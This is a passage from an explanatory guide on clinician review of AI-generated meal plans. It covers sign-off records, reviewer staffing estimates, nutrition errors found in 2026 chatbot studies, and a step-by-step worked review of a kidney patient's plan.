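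The reviewer can then make one of four decisions. Approving releases the text as it stands. Editing creates a new version, and the software should repeat the tests from the previous section on it, since a dietitian can also mistype a dose. Rejecting sends the draft back with a reason, and the operator can count these reasons to find the model's recurring errors. If the reviewer needs a fact that isn't on the screen, such as a recent potassium result, they should contact the user.

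A missed review deadline must never count as approval. The text stays unreleased, and the user gets a message explaining the delay and where to find help sooner.

### Tying the sign-off to one version

A specialist approves particular words for a particular person, using the sources of that day. The record has to fix all of these. For a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure, it might look like this:

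| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Text | Meal plan 4471, version 3, with its digital fingerprint |
| User's data | Answers of 5 October: age 58, high blood pressure, no regular medicines |
| Sources | Eleven guideline passages, each with its version |
| Failed checks | One claim about potassium, narrowed and tested again |
| Reviewer | Name, dietitian, registration number |
| Decision | Approved after a change to Tuesday's lunch |
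| Time | Opened at 10:02, signed at 10:09 |
| Expiry | 5 January, unless something ends the sign-off earlier |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the text. Changing even one character changes the code. Before the app displays the plan, it computes the code again and compares it with the recorded one. If somebody has changed 50 grams of nuts to 150, the codes won't match and the app can withhold the plan.

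The expiry date covers slow changes that nobody reports, such as gradual weight loss. Other events should end the sign-off immediately:

- **Regeneration.** If the man replaces Thursday's fish, the new dinner needs review, and so do the daily totals, because the dinner may contain far more salt.
- **Changed user data.** He reports that his doctor has prescribed ramipril, a blood pressure medicine that can raise potassium. The plan recommends a salt substitute made with potassium. Every word is the same as before, but the advice may now be dangerous.
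- **A changed guideline.** A new edition changes one of the eleven passages, and a dietitian has to decide whether the change matters for this plan.

When a sign-off ends, the app should stop describing the plan as reviewed and tell the user why. In the salt substitute case, someone should also contact the man the same day, because he may have a printed copy on his fridge.

Corrections need the same care. Under Alan's 2026 terms, a clinician who finds an error can give Mo instructions, and Mo then writes and sends the corrected message automatically. The clinician decides what needs correcting, but the member receives newly generated text. For a dose or a warning, it would be safer for the clinician to write the sentence or approve it before Mo sends it. The terms also allow clinicians to phone the member in urgent cases.

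### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an app produces 10,000 meal plans a day and a dietitian needs six minutes to review one. Both numbers are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with its own. The calculation is:

> reviewers = plans per day × minutes per plan ÷ (60 × hours per reviewer)

That gives 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, which would take 125 reviewers reading for eight hours each without a break. Nobody can do that well, so if each reviewer reads for six hours a day, the operator needs 167 on duty. If reviewers work five days a week and the app runs for seven, the operator has to employ 234, before allowing for holidays and illness.

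Six minutes may also be too short. The experts who rated the Cedars-Sinai visits spent about 20 minutes on each. A meal plan should take less time, because those experts had to read a transcript and score two sets of decisions, but 20-minute reviews would require about three times as many reviewer hours as six-minute ones.

The table again uses eight hours without a break so that the arrangements can be compared. Flagged plans are assumed to take 12 minutes each because they are the difficult ones.

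| Arrangement | Plans read per day | Minutes each | Hours per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every plan | 10,000 | 6 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Every plan, read slowly | 10,000 | 20 | 3,333 | 417 |
| 15% flagged | 1,500 | 12 | 300 | 38 |
| 50% flagged | 5,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 1% sample after release | 100 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

Flagging 15% of plans for review cuts the staff needed by more than two-thirds, but the other 8,500 plans a day reach users without review. If 1% of those contain a serious error, 85 people a day receive a faulty plan. If reviewers read 100 of the unflagged plans each day after release and missed nothing, they would find about one of these errors a day.

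The saving also depends on how healthy the users are. Patients in the Cedars-Sinai study had an average of 2.1 chronic conditions. If a diet app has similar users and treats every chronic condition as a trigger, it could easily flag half its plans and need 125 reviewers for those alone. The operator could limit its triggers to conditions that change the diet, but specialists should read a sample of the newly exempt plans before release to test that decision.

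A library of standard plans requires most of its review work in advance. One reviewer, spending an hour on each, would need about 63 working days to approve 500 plans. After that, there is little daily work until a source changes. These plans can serve healthy adults with common requests, which leaves the dietitians more time for kidney patients.

Daily averages don't show whether reviewers are available when questions arrive. Health workers using ASHABot sent 37% of their messages between 5 and 9 am, while the nurse-midwives were most active at lunchtime and sent no replies after 5 pm. The nurse-midwives agreed to answer 1,491 of 6,915 requests from the software, and some worried about the extra work and being accountable for their answers. Of the 264 questions that ASHABot forwarded, 19 received a consensus answer, after about 59 hours on average. By then, the health workers had usually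 found an answer elsewhere. The published results cover 107 days in 2024, so the service may have changed since.

The nurse-midwives did this on top of their normal jobs, without pay from the study. An operator that promises review needs to pay reviewers for their time and have them available when users send requests. It should also limit the queue by not accepting new orders that need review while the wait is longer than promised. Otherwise, reviewers could shorten the queue only by spending less than six minutes on each plan.

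## Errors found in AI-generated meal plans

A dietitian with six minutes for a plan can't recalculate every meal, so it helps to know where the errors usually are. In 2026, several groups asked chatbots for diets and checked the results with nutrition software, expert ratings or a checklist. The most common error was too little food. Foods that could harm a particular patient were rarer, but they are easy to miss because most of them are healthy for everyone else.

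### Energy and nutrient totals

A plan can contain fewer calories than the user asked for. Its calorie total can also fail to match the food it lists, which is worse because the user gets no warning.

Dobrowolski (2026), in *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, the first paper from a project called 3(LM)Diet, measured how far plans missed their target. In May 2026 he asked the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Microsoft 365 Copilot for 35-day plans for a healthy young adult. He wrote in Polish, as a user without expert knowledge might, and requested 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 calories a day. Professional dietary software then calculated what the menus contained. The typical shortfall was between 284 and 546 calories a day, depending on the product and the target. Only 71 of the 315 days came within 10% of the target:

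| Days out of 35 within 10% of the target | 2,000 calories | 2,500 calories | 3,000 calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| Copilot | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Dobrowolski suspects that missing fat contributed to the calorie shortfall, since some menus left out the oil or butter used in cooking. Fat supplied 20% to 30% of the energy, compared with the Polish standard of 30% to 40%. A tablespoon of oil contains about 120 calories, so a reviewer who finds a fried dish with no oil listed has probably found part of the shortfall. The request also capped the food budget at 110 złoty a week, which may have kept portions small.

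ChatGPT and Copilot met most of the vitamin and mineral standards. Gemini's 2,000-calorie plan had too little folate on 63% of days and too little calcium on 57%. None of the 315 days met the vitamin D standard, but this is a weak criticism of AI because people get most of their vitamin D from sunlight, and experts recommend supplements in countries like Poland that don't get enough sun.

Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026), in *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, checked the nutrient totals that chatbots stated against the foods in their menus. They used the records of six women with polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome, a proposed new name for polycystic ovary syndrome. ChatGPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 2.0 each wrote a three-day plan for every woman three times, which gave 216 daily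 menus. A dietitian who didn't know which model had written each menu entered the foods into nutrition software.

In the first plan for each woman, Gemini's stated energy was on average 531 calories a day too high. Claude's was 184 too low, ChatGPT's 118 too low and Mistral's 60 too high. Mistral's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so its small average error doesn't mean its individual totals were reliable.

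The researchers call a plan "masked low-energy" if its stated total is at least 1,400 calories a day but its food provides fewer than 1,200. All six Gemini plans met that criterion. The researchers chose 1,200 as a warning threshold because diets below it need professional supervision. They didn't calculate each woman's requirements, but a woman who followed one of these plans exactly would be on a strict diet without knowing it. A reviewer who checked only the stated total would approve the plan.

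The energy gap was even larger for adolescents. In *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026) invented four 15-year-olds: a boy and a girl who were overweight, and a boy and a girl with obesity. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat and Perplexity for three-day weight-loss plans, giving only each teenager's age, sex, height and weight. A dietitian who specialises in this age group wrote a one-day reference menu for each teenager.

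On average, the 60 AI menus contained 695 fewer calories a day than the dietitian's, with 115 grams less carbohydrate, 20 grams less protein and 16 grams less fat. The paper's discussion describes the protein as higher in the AI menus, but only the share of energy from protein was higher. Carbohydrate supplied about a third of the energy in the AI menus, compared with about 45% in the dietitian's.

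Part of that gap arose because the dietitian's plans and the chatbots' plans had different aims. The dietitian didn't cut energy for the two overweight teenagers, because at that weight the usual aim is to hold weight steady or slow the gain while they grow. The chatbots wrote weight-loss plans for all four. For a reviewer, this difference matters more than the exact figure, because someone has to ask whether a target makes sense for the person before checking whether the plan meets it.

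### Portions that nobody can calculate

Recalculating a plan's totals requires knowing how much of each food it includes. Çalık and colleagues found portions too unclear to calculate in three of the six Gemini plans and one of Mistral's, although the prompt specified grams. Bilen and colleagues found phrases such as "one bowl" and substituted standard portions, so their totals depend partly on those assumptions. Dobrowolski had to ask ChatGPT and Gemini again for missing days and food weights, which many users wouldn't think to do.

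Even amounts given in grams can be ambiguous. A hundred grams of rice has about 350 calories if weighed dry and about 130 if weighed cooked. A plan that doesn't specify dry or cooked weight can't go to a user, even if its other figures are good.

### Allergens and foods that are wrong for the patient

There is little evidence on how often current models put an allergen into a meal plan. Çalık and colleagues left allergies out of their requests. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Med-Diet* that an earlier study of 56 ChatGPT diets for hypothetical people with food allergies found mistakes in portions and calories. Software can check every ingredient against a user's declared allergens if the plan lists the ingredients of mixed dishes and sauces.

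The closest good evidence concerns coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut. *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 76 invented patients, some of whom had the disease. Its checklist included things a plan must not contain, such as bulgur or bread for these patients. Across all conditions, the models averaged 94% on such prohibitions, far higher than on anything else in the checklist. Models seem good at leaving out what a well-known rule forbids.

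AI-generated meal plans do worse when the food causing the problem is normally healthy. Wang, Cheng and colleagues built a diet planner called Med-Diet by adding dietary guidelines for 17 diseases and a fixed plan format to DeepSeek-R1. They compared it with plain DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GLM-Z1-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on the records of 79 patients at a Chinese hospital. Fourteen specialists rated the plans without knowing which model had written them.

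GPT-4o recommended kelp soup to patients with hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid. Kelp is very rich in iodine, which the thyroid uses to make hormones, so it can make the condition worse. Llama-3.3-70B recommended purine-rich seafood to patients with gout. The body turns purines into uric acid, which can form the crystals that cause gout pain. The researchers report these as examples without counts, so they show what to look for but not how often such errors occur.

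An older test of ChatGPT, which they also describe, covered menus for people on haemodialysis, whose kidneys can't remove enough potassium. Fruit high in potassium made up as much as 28% of a day's menu, against a guideline limit of 10%, yet the accompanying text described the menu as suitable for kidney patients. Reviewers should therefore give no weight to claims within a plan that it is safe.

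Medicines can also make a food unsuitable. The hazards in the answers that Göz and colleagues collected included potassium advice that ignored a blood pressure medicine known to raise potassium. Another type of error was a metformin dose above the limit for the patient's kidney function, although a meal plan has no reason to set a dose.

### Invented principles

Wang, Cheng and colleagues also found that GLM-Z1-32B cited dietary regimens and principles that don't exist, but again they give no count. In the ovarian syndrome study, both reviewing dietitians identified a definite claim of treatment or cure in one Gemini plan. They did not both identify supplement or medicine dosing in any plan.

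Source attribution should catch most invented nutrition principles, because no approved passage will contain them. Without linked sources, they are harder for a reviewer to spot, because a made-up rule about combining foods can look much like a real one. Even an experienced dietitian may assume it comes from a guideline she hasn't read.

### When two conditions need different diets

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many people who need a special diet have several. Whole grains and pulses are good for people with diabetes, but they contain potassium and phosphorus, which people with kidney disease may have to limit. A low-carbohydrate diet with plenty of meat can bring on gout.

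Early chatbots handled complex cases badly. In one test that Göz and colleagues describe, three of ten chatbots advised the same patient to eat both more and less protein. Ponzo, Rosato and colleagues also reported low accuracy in complex cases in *Comparison of the Accuracy, Completeness, Reproducibility, and Consistency of Different AI Chatbots* (2024). For one day's menu, the calories ChatGPT 4.0 stated differed by 45.5% from a dietitian's calculation.

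Göz and colleagues wanted to measure conflicts between diets separately from everything else. Of their 76 patients, 24 had one condition, 32 had two whose diets conflict, eight had two whose diets agree, and 12 had three. The conditions were type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease. Each model received every case in Turkish and in English and had to set daily targets, write a one-day menu and explain which foods and medicines needed care. This produced 1,368 answers.

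#### How the scoring works

A dietitian reviewed 53 rules before the test, correcting four, and the researchers turned them into a checklist for each patient. An item could be something the answer had to contain, something it had to avoid, or a conflict it had to resolve in a particular way. Items about safety or central targets had a weight of 2 and the rest had a weight of 1. An answer earned full credit for an item, half credit if it was incomplete or slightly off, or none:

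> weighted coverage = sum of (weight × credit) ÷ sum of all weights

An answer scores 5 out of 7, or 0.71, if it fully meets two items of weight 2, half-meets a third item of weight 2 and misses one item of weight 1. The conflict score is stricter because it gives no credit for partial solutions. It is the share of conflict items that the answer resolves completely.

Three or four language models graded each answer, and none of them graded answers from its own developer. The dietitian then rated 24 answers without seeing the models' names or the grades. She agreed with the panel on 271 of 300 items. The panel had flagged all eight answers she considered dangerous, though eight is too few to show that it would rarely miss a dangerous answer.

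#### One patient's conflict

One patient is a 46-year-old woman with obesity and moderately to severely reduced kidney function. She is 156 cm tall, weighs 91.5 kg and takes losartan, a blood pressure medicine that can raise blood potassium.

The study's rules use an adjusted body weight of 66.7 kg for her, which is her ideal weight (about 58 kg) plus a quarter of the excess. For obesity alone, they would set protein at 1.0 to 1.5 grams per kilogram, or 67 to 100 grams a day, to protect muscle during weight loss. For her kidneys, the range is 0.55 to 0.8 grams per kilogram, or 37 to 53 grams a day. These ranges don't overlap, so the approved solution is to keep to the kidney limit, aim for gradual weight loss and watch for malnutrition.

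The calorie recommendations for her conditions also conflict. The study's formulas would give her roughly 1,310 to 1,560 calories a day for obesity alone. The kidney rule sets a minimum of 25 calories per kilogram, or 1,668 a day for her, because people who eat little protein and few calories can start to lose muscle. Her target was therefore 1,668 to 1,868 calories.

GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, set her protein at about 50 grams and warned against protein powders, which all three judges accepted. It then recommended about 1,500 calories "to support gradual weight loss", a normal figure for obesity but too low under the kidney rule. Its conflict score was 0.50 because it resolved one of the two conflicts. Two of the three judges also flagged the answer as a safety risk.

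This error is hard to see because many dietitians would recommend 1,500 calories for a woman of her size without kidney disease, and some might defend that target even in her case. The researchers concede that guidelines leave room for individual judgement and that other targets could be correct.

#### Results

| Model | Coverage, English | Coverage, Turkish | Conflicts resolved, English | Conflicts resolved, Turkish |
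|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Cosmos-8B | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Trendyol-LLM-7B | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

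The conflict columns include patients with three conditions. For Turkish patients with exactly two conflicting conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.84 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.78, so even these models failed to fully resolve about one conflict in five or six. For Turkish patients with a single condition, their answers covered about 90% of the checklist. None of those 48 answers received a safety flag, although by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

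The two scores aren't directly comparable, because only coverage gives credit for partial solutions. When both give half credit, the nine models averaged 0.59 on conflicts and 0.65 on coverage of what an answer had to contain. Conflicts are still harder, but the gap is smaller than in the table.

Overall coverage was no lower for patients with more conditions. In English, it averaged 0.71 for one condition, 0.71 for conflicting pairs and 0.72 for three conditions. A typical checklist for a conflicting pair has twelve items, only one of which concerns the conflict, so an answer can get that item wrong and still score well. An operator that tracks only an overall quality score won't see these errors.

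Safety flags were most common for kidney patients, who made up 24 of the 76 cases but 97 of the 135 flagged answers from the six stronger models. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 5% to 8% of their answers flagged. These rates are less certain than the coverage scores because the judges were unanimous on whether an answer was dangerous only 45% of the time.

The test may overstate how well the models perform, since the invented records were complete and tidy. However, the researchers ran the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models at a low reasoning setting, and these models might resolve more conflicts at a higher one.

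They didn't test whether giving the models the guidelines would help. The Med-Diet results hint that it may not be enough, though they include only six patients with conflicting needs, too few to settle the matter. Med-Diet clearly beat plain DeepSeek-R1 on common diseases, but on those six patients the difference was too small to rule out chance (3.94 against 3.69 out of 5).

### The same request, a different plan

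A reviewer's assessment of one plan doesn't apply to the next, even if the request is identical. Nutrition Insight's *AI diet plans match on quality but differ on water footprint* describes a 2026 study of 45 plans based on the EAT-Lancet diet, a largely plant-based eating pattern designed for health and the environment. ChatGPT (5.5 Instant), Claude (Opus 4.8) and Gemini (3 Flash) each wrote three plans for each of five health scenarios, with every request in a new session.

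The average diet scores were 37.9 out of 45 for Gemini, 36.8 for Claude and 36.3 for ChatGPT. Scores for repeated runs of the same request differed by 2.4 to 3.1 points on average, and sometimes by 5 to 8, so the score depended more on the run than on the product. ChatGPT's plans for high blood pressure had much more sodium than the other products' plans, though with three plans per product this may be chance. Başak Öney, one of the researchers, advises treating any single plan as a draft.

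Çalık and colleagues measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when plans differ mainly because the patients differ, and close to 0 when they differ mainly because the request was run again. ChatGPT-4 reached 0.76 for energy and 0.83 for protein. The other three models stayed below 0.5 on every nutrient, so differences between the women explained less than half of the variation in their plans. These estimates are rough because they are based on only six women.

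Plans can also fail to adapt to the user. *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management* reports that menus hardly varied with the user's body mass index and activity level, but differed when the researchers repeated the same request later.

### How AI compares with dietitians

Some evidence favours AI. In a 2023 study that Göz and colleagues cite, graders who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's answers to eight common nutrition questions at least as highly as dietitians' answers. Leading models also pass dietitians' registration examinations with scores above 88%. But these tests measure knowledge, and a model that correctly states the recommended protein intake can still write a menu that doesn't reach it.

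The Med-Diet team had two nutritionists create meal plans for nine patients in two rounds a week apart, writing the plans on their own in one round and editing Med-Diet's drafts in the other. The median time per plan fell from 17.5 minutes to 13 with the drafts. Three experts rated the edited drafts higher for accuracy than the plans written without Med-Diet (3.96 against 3.19 out of 5) and said they would be more willing to recommend them. Scores for safety and nutritional balance didn't differ significantly. The nutritionists saw the same patients twice, which may explain some of the time saved.

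Thirteen minutes is also more than twice the six assumed in the previous section, but these plans were for hospital patients, several of whom had rare or complex diseases. Plans for healthy users should take less time.

High ratings don't show that a plan is accurate. In 2024, when chatbots were much weaker, only 5 of 67 experts in one study could identify the AI-written diet plan. AI plans already looked professional at the time, but ChatGPT could misstate a day's calories by almost half. In the Med-Diet comparison, specialists who rated the same plan often disagreed, and nobody checked the nutrients by calculating them.

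In the ovarian syndrome study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best expert rating, with a median of 92.5 out of 100, but it understated the fat in its plans by an average of 27 grams a day. The two dietitians scored the same 24 plans on whether each plan's figures were consistent with each other, and they gave the same score only 58% of the time.

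## Reviewing a generated meal plan step by step

Two dietitians who read the same plan can reach different verdicts simply because they checked different things. The profession has had a standard order of work since 2003, when the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics adopted the Nutrition Care Process. eNCPT, the Academy's online manual for the process, defines four steps:

- **Assessment.** The dietitian collects the person's food history, test results, body measurements, physical signs and background.
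- **Nutrition diagnosis.** The dietitian names the specific problem with the person's nutrition.
- **Intervention.** The dietitian chooses an action aimed at the cause of that problem.
- **Monitoring and evaluation.** The dietitian finds out whether the person is reaching the goals.

A nutrition diagnosis differs from a medical one. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* gives the example of a patient whose medical diagnosis is chronic kidney disease and whose nutrition diagnosis might be that they eat too little protein.

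A chatbot that receives a request for a meal plan usually goes straight to the third step. The reviewer therefore has to do the first two before judging the draft, and has to go back to them whenever a new fact turns up. In practice, the work comes down to seven checks:

| Check | Evidence needed | Decision | Finding that stops release | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data and aims | Dated measurements and blood results, medicines, a food record, the person's own goal | Is there enough to plan from? | A target depends on a missing or outdated fact | Software finds the gaps; a conversation fills them |
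| 2. Need for direct care | Weight history, illnesses, appetite | Is a written plan enough for this person? | Signs of malnutrition, or another condition that needs an appointment | Software applies cut-offs; a dietitian decides |
| 3. Targets | Current guidelines, body weight | Which guideline applies, and what amounts follow? | Guidelines conflict and nobody has recorded a reason for choosing one | A dietitian chooses; software multiplies |
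| 4. Recalculation | The weight of every food, a food composition database | Do the portions meet the targets? | Energy is over 10% off, protein is far off, or a portion is too vague to calculate | Software, after a person has checked the food matches |
| 5. Allergens, medicines and disease limits | Full ingredients, doses, recent blood results | Could any food or dose cause harm? | An allergen, an abnormal blood result or a dose above its limit | Software flags; the prescriber decides about medicines |
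| 6. Cost, culture and feasibility | Budget, kitchen, household, customs | Will the person buy, cook and eat this? | The person can't afford or won't eat a main part of the plan | Only a conversation |
| 7. Monitoring | Starting values, a contact in the care team | What should the person measure, and when should they stop? | Nobody will receive the results | A dietitian writes; software sends reminders |

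In this invented case, a 64-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. She is 165 cm tall, weighs 72 kg, and takes metformin for her diabetes and lisinopril for her blood pressure. She asks a diet app for a plan that will keep her weight steady and protect her kidneys. The draft for Monday states 1,800 calories (kcal) and lists 90 grams of protein, 180 grams of carbohydrate and 50 grams of fat.

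### Data, screening and diagnosis

Her form includes a blood test from 24 August with an eGFR of 38, which means moderately to severely reduced kidney function (stage 3b). The potassium field is blank. Software can detect the blank and hold the plan, but someone has to get the number. The dietitian phones her, and she reads 4.6 mmol/L from the same report, a value within the usual range of about 3.5 to 5.0. She also sends a three-day food record, which averages 1,800 calories, 92 grams of protein and 215 grams of carbohydrate a day.

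The main danger to screen for is protein-energy wasting, in which people with kidney disease lose muscle and fat. *Nutritional and Metabolic Interventions to Prevent and Treat Protein–Energy Wasting* lists the diagnostic cut-offs, which include a body mass index below 23, unintentional weight loss of 5% in three months, and eating less than 25 calories per kilogram of body weight a day for at least two months.

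Her body mass index is 26.4 and she says her weight hasn't changed in a year, so the review can continue. If she had weighed 76 kg in July, she would have lost just over 5%. Software could calculate that, but it couldn't determine whether she meant to lose the weight. If the loss was unintentional, the dietitian should withhold the plan and arrange an appointment. The same applies if she is on dialysis, which would raise her protein target to 1.0 to 1.2 grams per kilogram.

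Dietitians write a nutrition diagnosis as one sentence that links the problem, its cause and the signs of it. Elin Lövestam of Uppsala University explains this format in an abstract for *The 11th Nordic Nutrition Conference NNC2016* (2016). For this woman, the sentence could be "Protein intake too high for her kidney disease, related to never having had advice on amounts, as shown by a food record averaging 92 grams a day." Once the dietitian has written that down, it is obvious that the draft, at 90 grams, would not fix her problem.

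Some evidence suggests that recording this reasoning helps patients. *Development and validation of the Nutrition Care Process Assessment* reports that, at one US veterans' facility, the odds of resolving a nutrition problem were 38% higher for each extra point a dietitian's notes scored in an audit. *Documentation of the evidence-diagnosis link predicts nutrition diagnosis resolution* describes a similar association in a diabetes registry. Neither result shows that the notes caused the improvement, since dietitians who write careful notes may also give better care.

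### Targets from a named guideline

KDIGO's 2024 guideline suggests less than 2 grams of sodium a day, and Guideline Central's *Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* lists this with the same weak grade as the protein recommendation. The protein recommendation, 0.8 grams per kilogram a day, covers her stage of the disease, so at 72 kg her target is about 58 grams a day.

A reviewer could defend a lower number. KDOQI, the main US guideline on nutrition in kidney disease, gives 0.6 to 0.8 grams per kilogram for people who also have diabetes, but *Nutritional and Dietary Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* says this range rests on expert opinion. The Austrian guideline *Diabetic kidney disease (Update 2026)* also uses 0.8 and adds that eating less protein than that doesn't seem to help further. Eating less than 0.8 for two months or more is also on the list of warning signs for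 wasting. For a woman who isn't seeing a dietitian regularly, 0.8 is the safer choice.

The more likely mistake is using the wrong number from the right guideline. KDIGO also advises people whose kidney disease may get worse not to exceed 1.3 grams per kilogram, which for her is 94 grams. The draft's 90 grams is 1.25 grams per kilogram, so a program that had stored the upper limit as the target would approve the draft.

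Kidney specialists disagree about how much limiting protein matters. NephJC's *The KDIGO 2024 CKD Guidelines*, a commentary for nephrologists, objects that most of the data on low-protein diets predate the wide use of today's kidney-protecting drugs. A newer study, *Protein Intake and Kidney Outcomes in Nondialysis Chronic Kidney Disease* (Beberashvili, Baevsky and colleagues, 2026), estimated protein intake from 24-hour urine collections in 1,441 adults with stage 3 or 4 disease. People who ate less than 1.0 gram per kilogram had a lower risk of the combined outcome of losing half their kidney function, starting dialysis or dying. Because the study was observational, other differences between the groups may explain the result. Given evidence of this quality, a plan is worth holding up if it provides 90 grams of protein every day, but not if it provides 62 grams on one day.

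KDOQI recommends 25 to 35 calories per kilogram a day, according to *Personalized Nutrition in Chronic Kidney Disease*, which gives her a range of 1,800 to 2,520 calories. A standard formula based on her age, sex, height, weight and light activity gives about 1,750, and her food record shows a steady weight on 1,800. The draft's stated target is therefore right for her, though it leaves no room for a shortfall.

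The reviewer also has to confirm that these guidelines are still current. KDIGO describes its 2024 guideline as the current global standard while it updates the chapter on slowing the disease, mainly because of new drugs. KDIGO (2026) also published a draft guideline on diabetes with kidney disease, open for comment until 13 April. That draft focuses on definitions and risk, glucose monitoring and medicines, so her protein target probably won't change.

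### Recalculating Monday

The quickest test needs no food data at all. Protein and carbohydrate provide about 4 calories per gram and fat about 9:

> 90 × 4 + 180 × 4 + 50 × 9 = 360 + 720 + 450 = 1,530 kcal

The draft states 1,800 calories, so 270 (15%) are missing. For her, 1,530 calories is 21 per kilogram of body weight, below the cut-off of 25 for wasting.

This test shows that the figures disagree, but not which is wrong, because the model generated both the grams and the total. Software checks this by multiplying the weight of each food by its values in a food composition database, such as the US Department of Agriculture's FoodData Central. If the portions contain almost the same grams of nutrients as the draft lists, the menu is too small and needs more food. If the portions come to 1,800 calories, only the list of nutrients needs correcting.

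It is tempting to enlarge every portion by 18% to reach 1,800. That would raise her protein to 106 grams, or 1.47 per kilogram, which is over even the ceiling. The dietitian has to take protein out while putting energy in:

| Change to Monday's menu | Protein | Carbohydrate | Fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 90 g | 180 g | 50 g |
| Cooked chicken breast: 90 g at dinner instead of 200 g over two meals | −34 g | 0 | −4 g |
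| Cooked brown rice: 100 g more at lunch | +3 g | +26 g | +1 g |
| One apple (130 g) as a snack | 0 | +18 g | 0 |
| Olive oil: two more tablespoons (27 g), split between lunch and dinner | 0 | 0 | +27 g |
| **Corrected** | **59 g** | **224 g** | **74 g** |

The corrected menu provides 1,798 calories, half of them from carbohydrate, which is a usual share in kidney disease. Adding 44 grams of carbohydrate is reasonable despite the patient's diabetes because the new total is close to the 215 grams she already eats, and the dietitian has spread the extra over two occasions.

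Software does the arithmetic reliably if each food is matched to the right database entry. Drained and undrained beans, for example, have different entries. Software also can't count an ingredient that the plan leaves out. The corrected menu contains about 1,700 milligrams of sodium, under the limit of 2,000, but that excludes any salt she adds. Half a teaspoon in the cooking would bring the total to about 2,850. The plan therefore has to specify how much salt she can add, and an eighth of a teaspoon a day keeps her just under the limit.

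### Potassium and metformin

She has no allergies, and software finds none of the foods she listed to avoid among the ingredients. On the disease limits, *Mediterranean Diet and Chronic Kidney Disease (CKD)* explains that KDOQI doesn't recommend restricting potassium unless blood levels are abnormal. Hers is normal, so the beans and fruit in the draft can stay, even though many diet sheets for kidney patients forbid bananas, tomatoes and beans because of their potassium. The changes to Monday's menu hardly affect its potassium.

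If the patient's potassium had been 5.6, the dietitian would have had to stop and contact the patient's doctor, because lisinopril, like ramipril, can raise potassium. The plan must also include a warning against potassium-based salt substitutes for the same reason.

The medicine check shows a more urgent problem: her metformin dose is twice what is recommended for her kidney function. She takes 1,000 mg twice a day, and her eGFR is 38. *Diabetes Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (de Boer, Khunti and colleagues, 2022), a consensus report by the American Diabetes Association and KDIGO, recommends reducing the dose to 1,000 mg a day when eGFR is between 30 and 44. Metformin leaves the body through the kidneys, and if it builds up it can contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare but dangerous excess of acid in the blood.

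The regulator's text for her tablets takes precedence over a consensus report, so the dietitian asks a pharmacist to check it as well. KDIGO's new draft covers medicines, so the operator should recheck this limit when the final version appears.

Software can compare 2,000 with 1,000 and flag the difference, but neither the software nor the dietitian should tell her to halve her tablets. There may be a newer kidney test that isn't in the app, or her doctor may already be changing her treatment. The dietitian contacts the doctor and holds the plan until the doctor answers, because a lower dose could raise her blood sugar and change what she needs to monitor. The doctor confirms the eGFR and reduces the dose to 500 mg twice a day.

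If she had been taking insulin or gliclazide, which can lower blood sugar too much, the dietitian would also have had to agree the amount of carbohydrate in each meal with the prescriber before the plan was released.

### What only she can answer

In its *Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2024), CHCPBC, which regulates dietitians in British Columbia, lists income, food literacy and cooking skills among the things that AI doesn't understand about a client. It also tells dietitians to check that generated plans fit the client's culture. Going through the actual menus with clients is more useful than asking about budget and religion on a form, because people often can't say in advance what will make them give up on a diet.

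On the phone, she says that fresh salmon on Thursday is too expensive and that she cooks one evening meal for four people, usually dal and rice. The dietitian replaces the salmon with a measured portion of the family's dal. Lentils contain protein, carbohydrate and potassium, so Thursday's menu goes back to the fourth check, and the software recalculates the whole day.

If she had refused most of the menus, the right decision would have been to reject the draft, because even a plan with perfect totals is useless if she stops following it after two days.

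### Monitoring and the sign-off note

Under the monitoring instructions, she will weigh herself once a week and contact the dietitian if she loses more than 2 kg in a month. She will have her potassium, kidney function and HbA1c (average blood sugar) tested in three months. If she has vomiting or diarrhoea and can't keep fluids down, she should phone her doctor or pharmacist the same day, because she may need to pause metformin and lisinopril.

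Many dietitians write their notes under the headings assessment, diagnosis, intervention, monitoring and evaluation, known as ADIME, which follow the care process directly, according to eatrightPRO's *Nutrition Care Process Overview*. *Consensus on the standard terminology used in the nutrition care* recommends this format for adults with kidney disease. Her sign-off note could look like this, with the version record attached:

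| Part | Entry |
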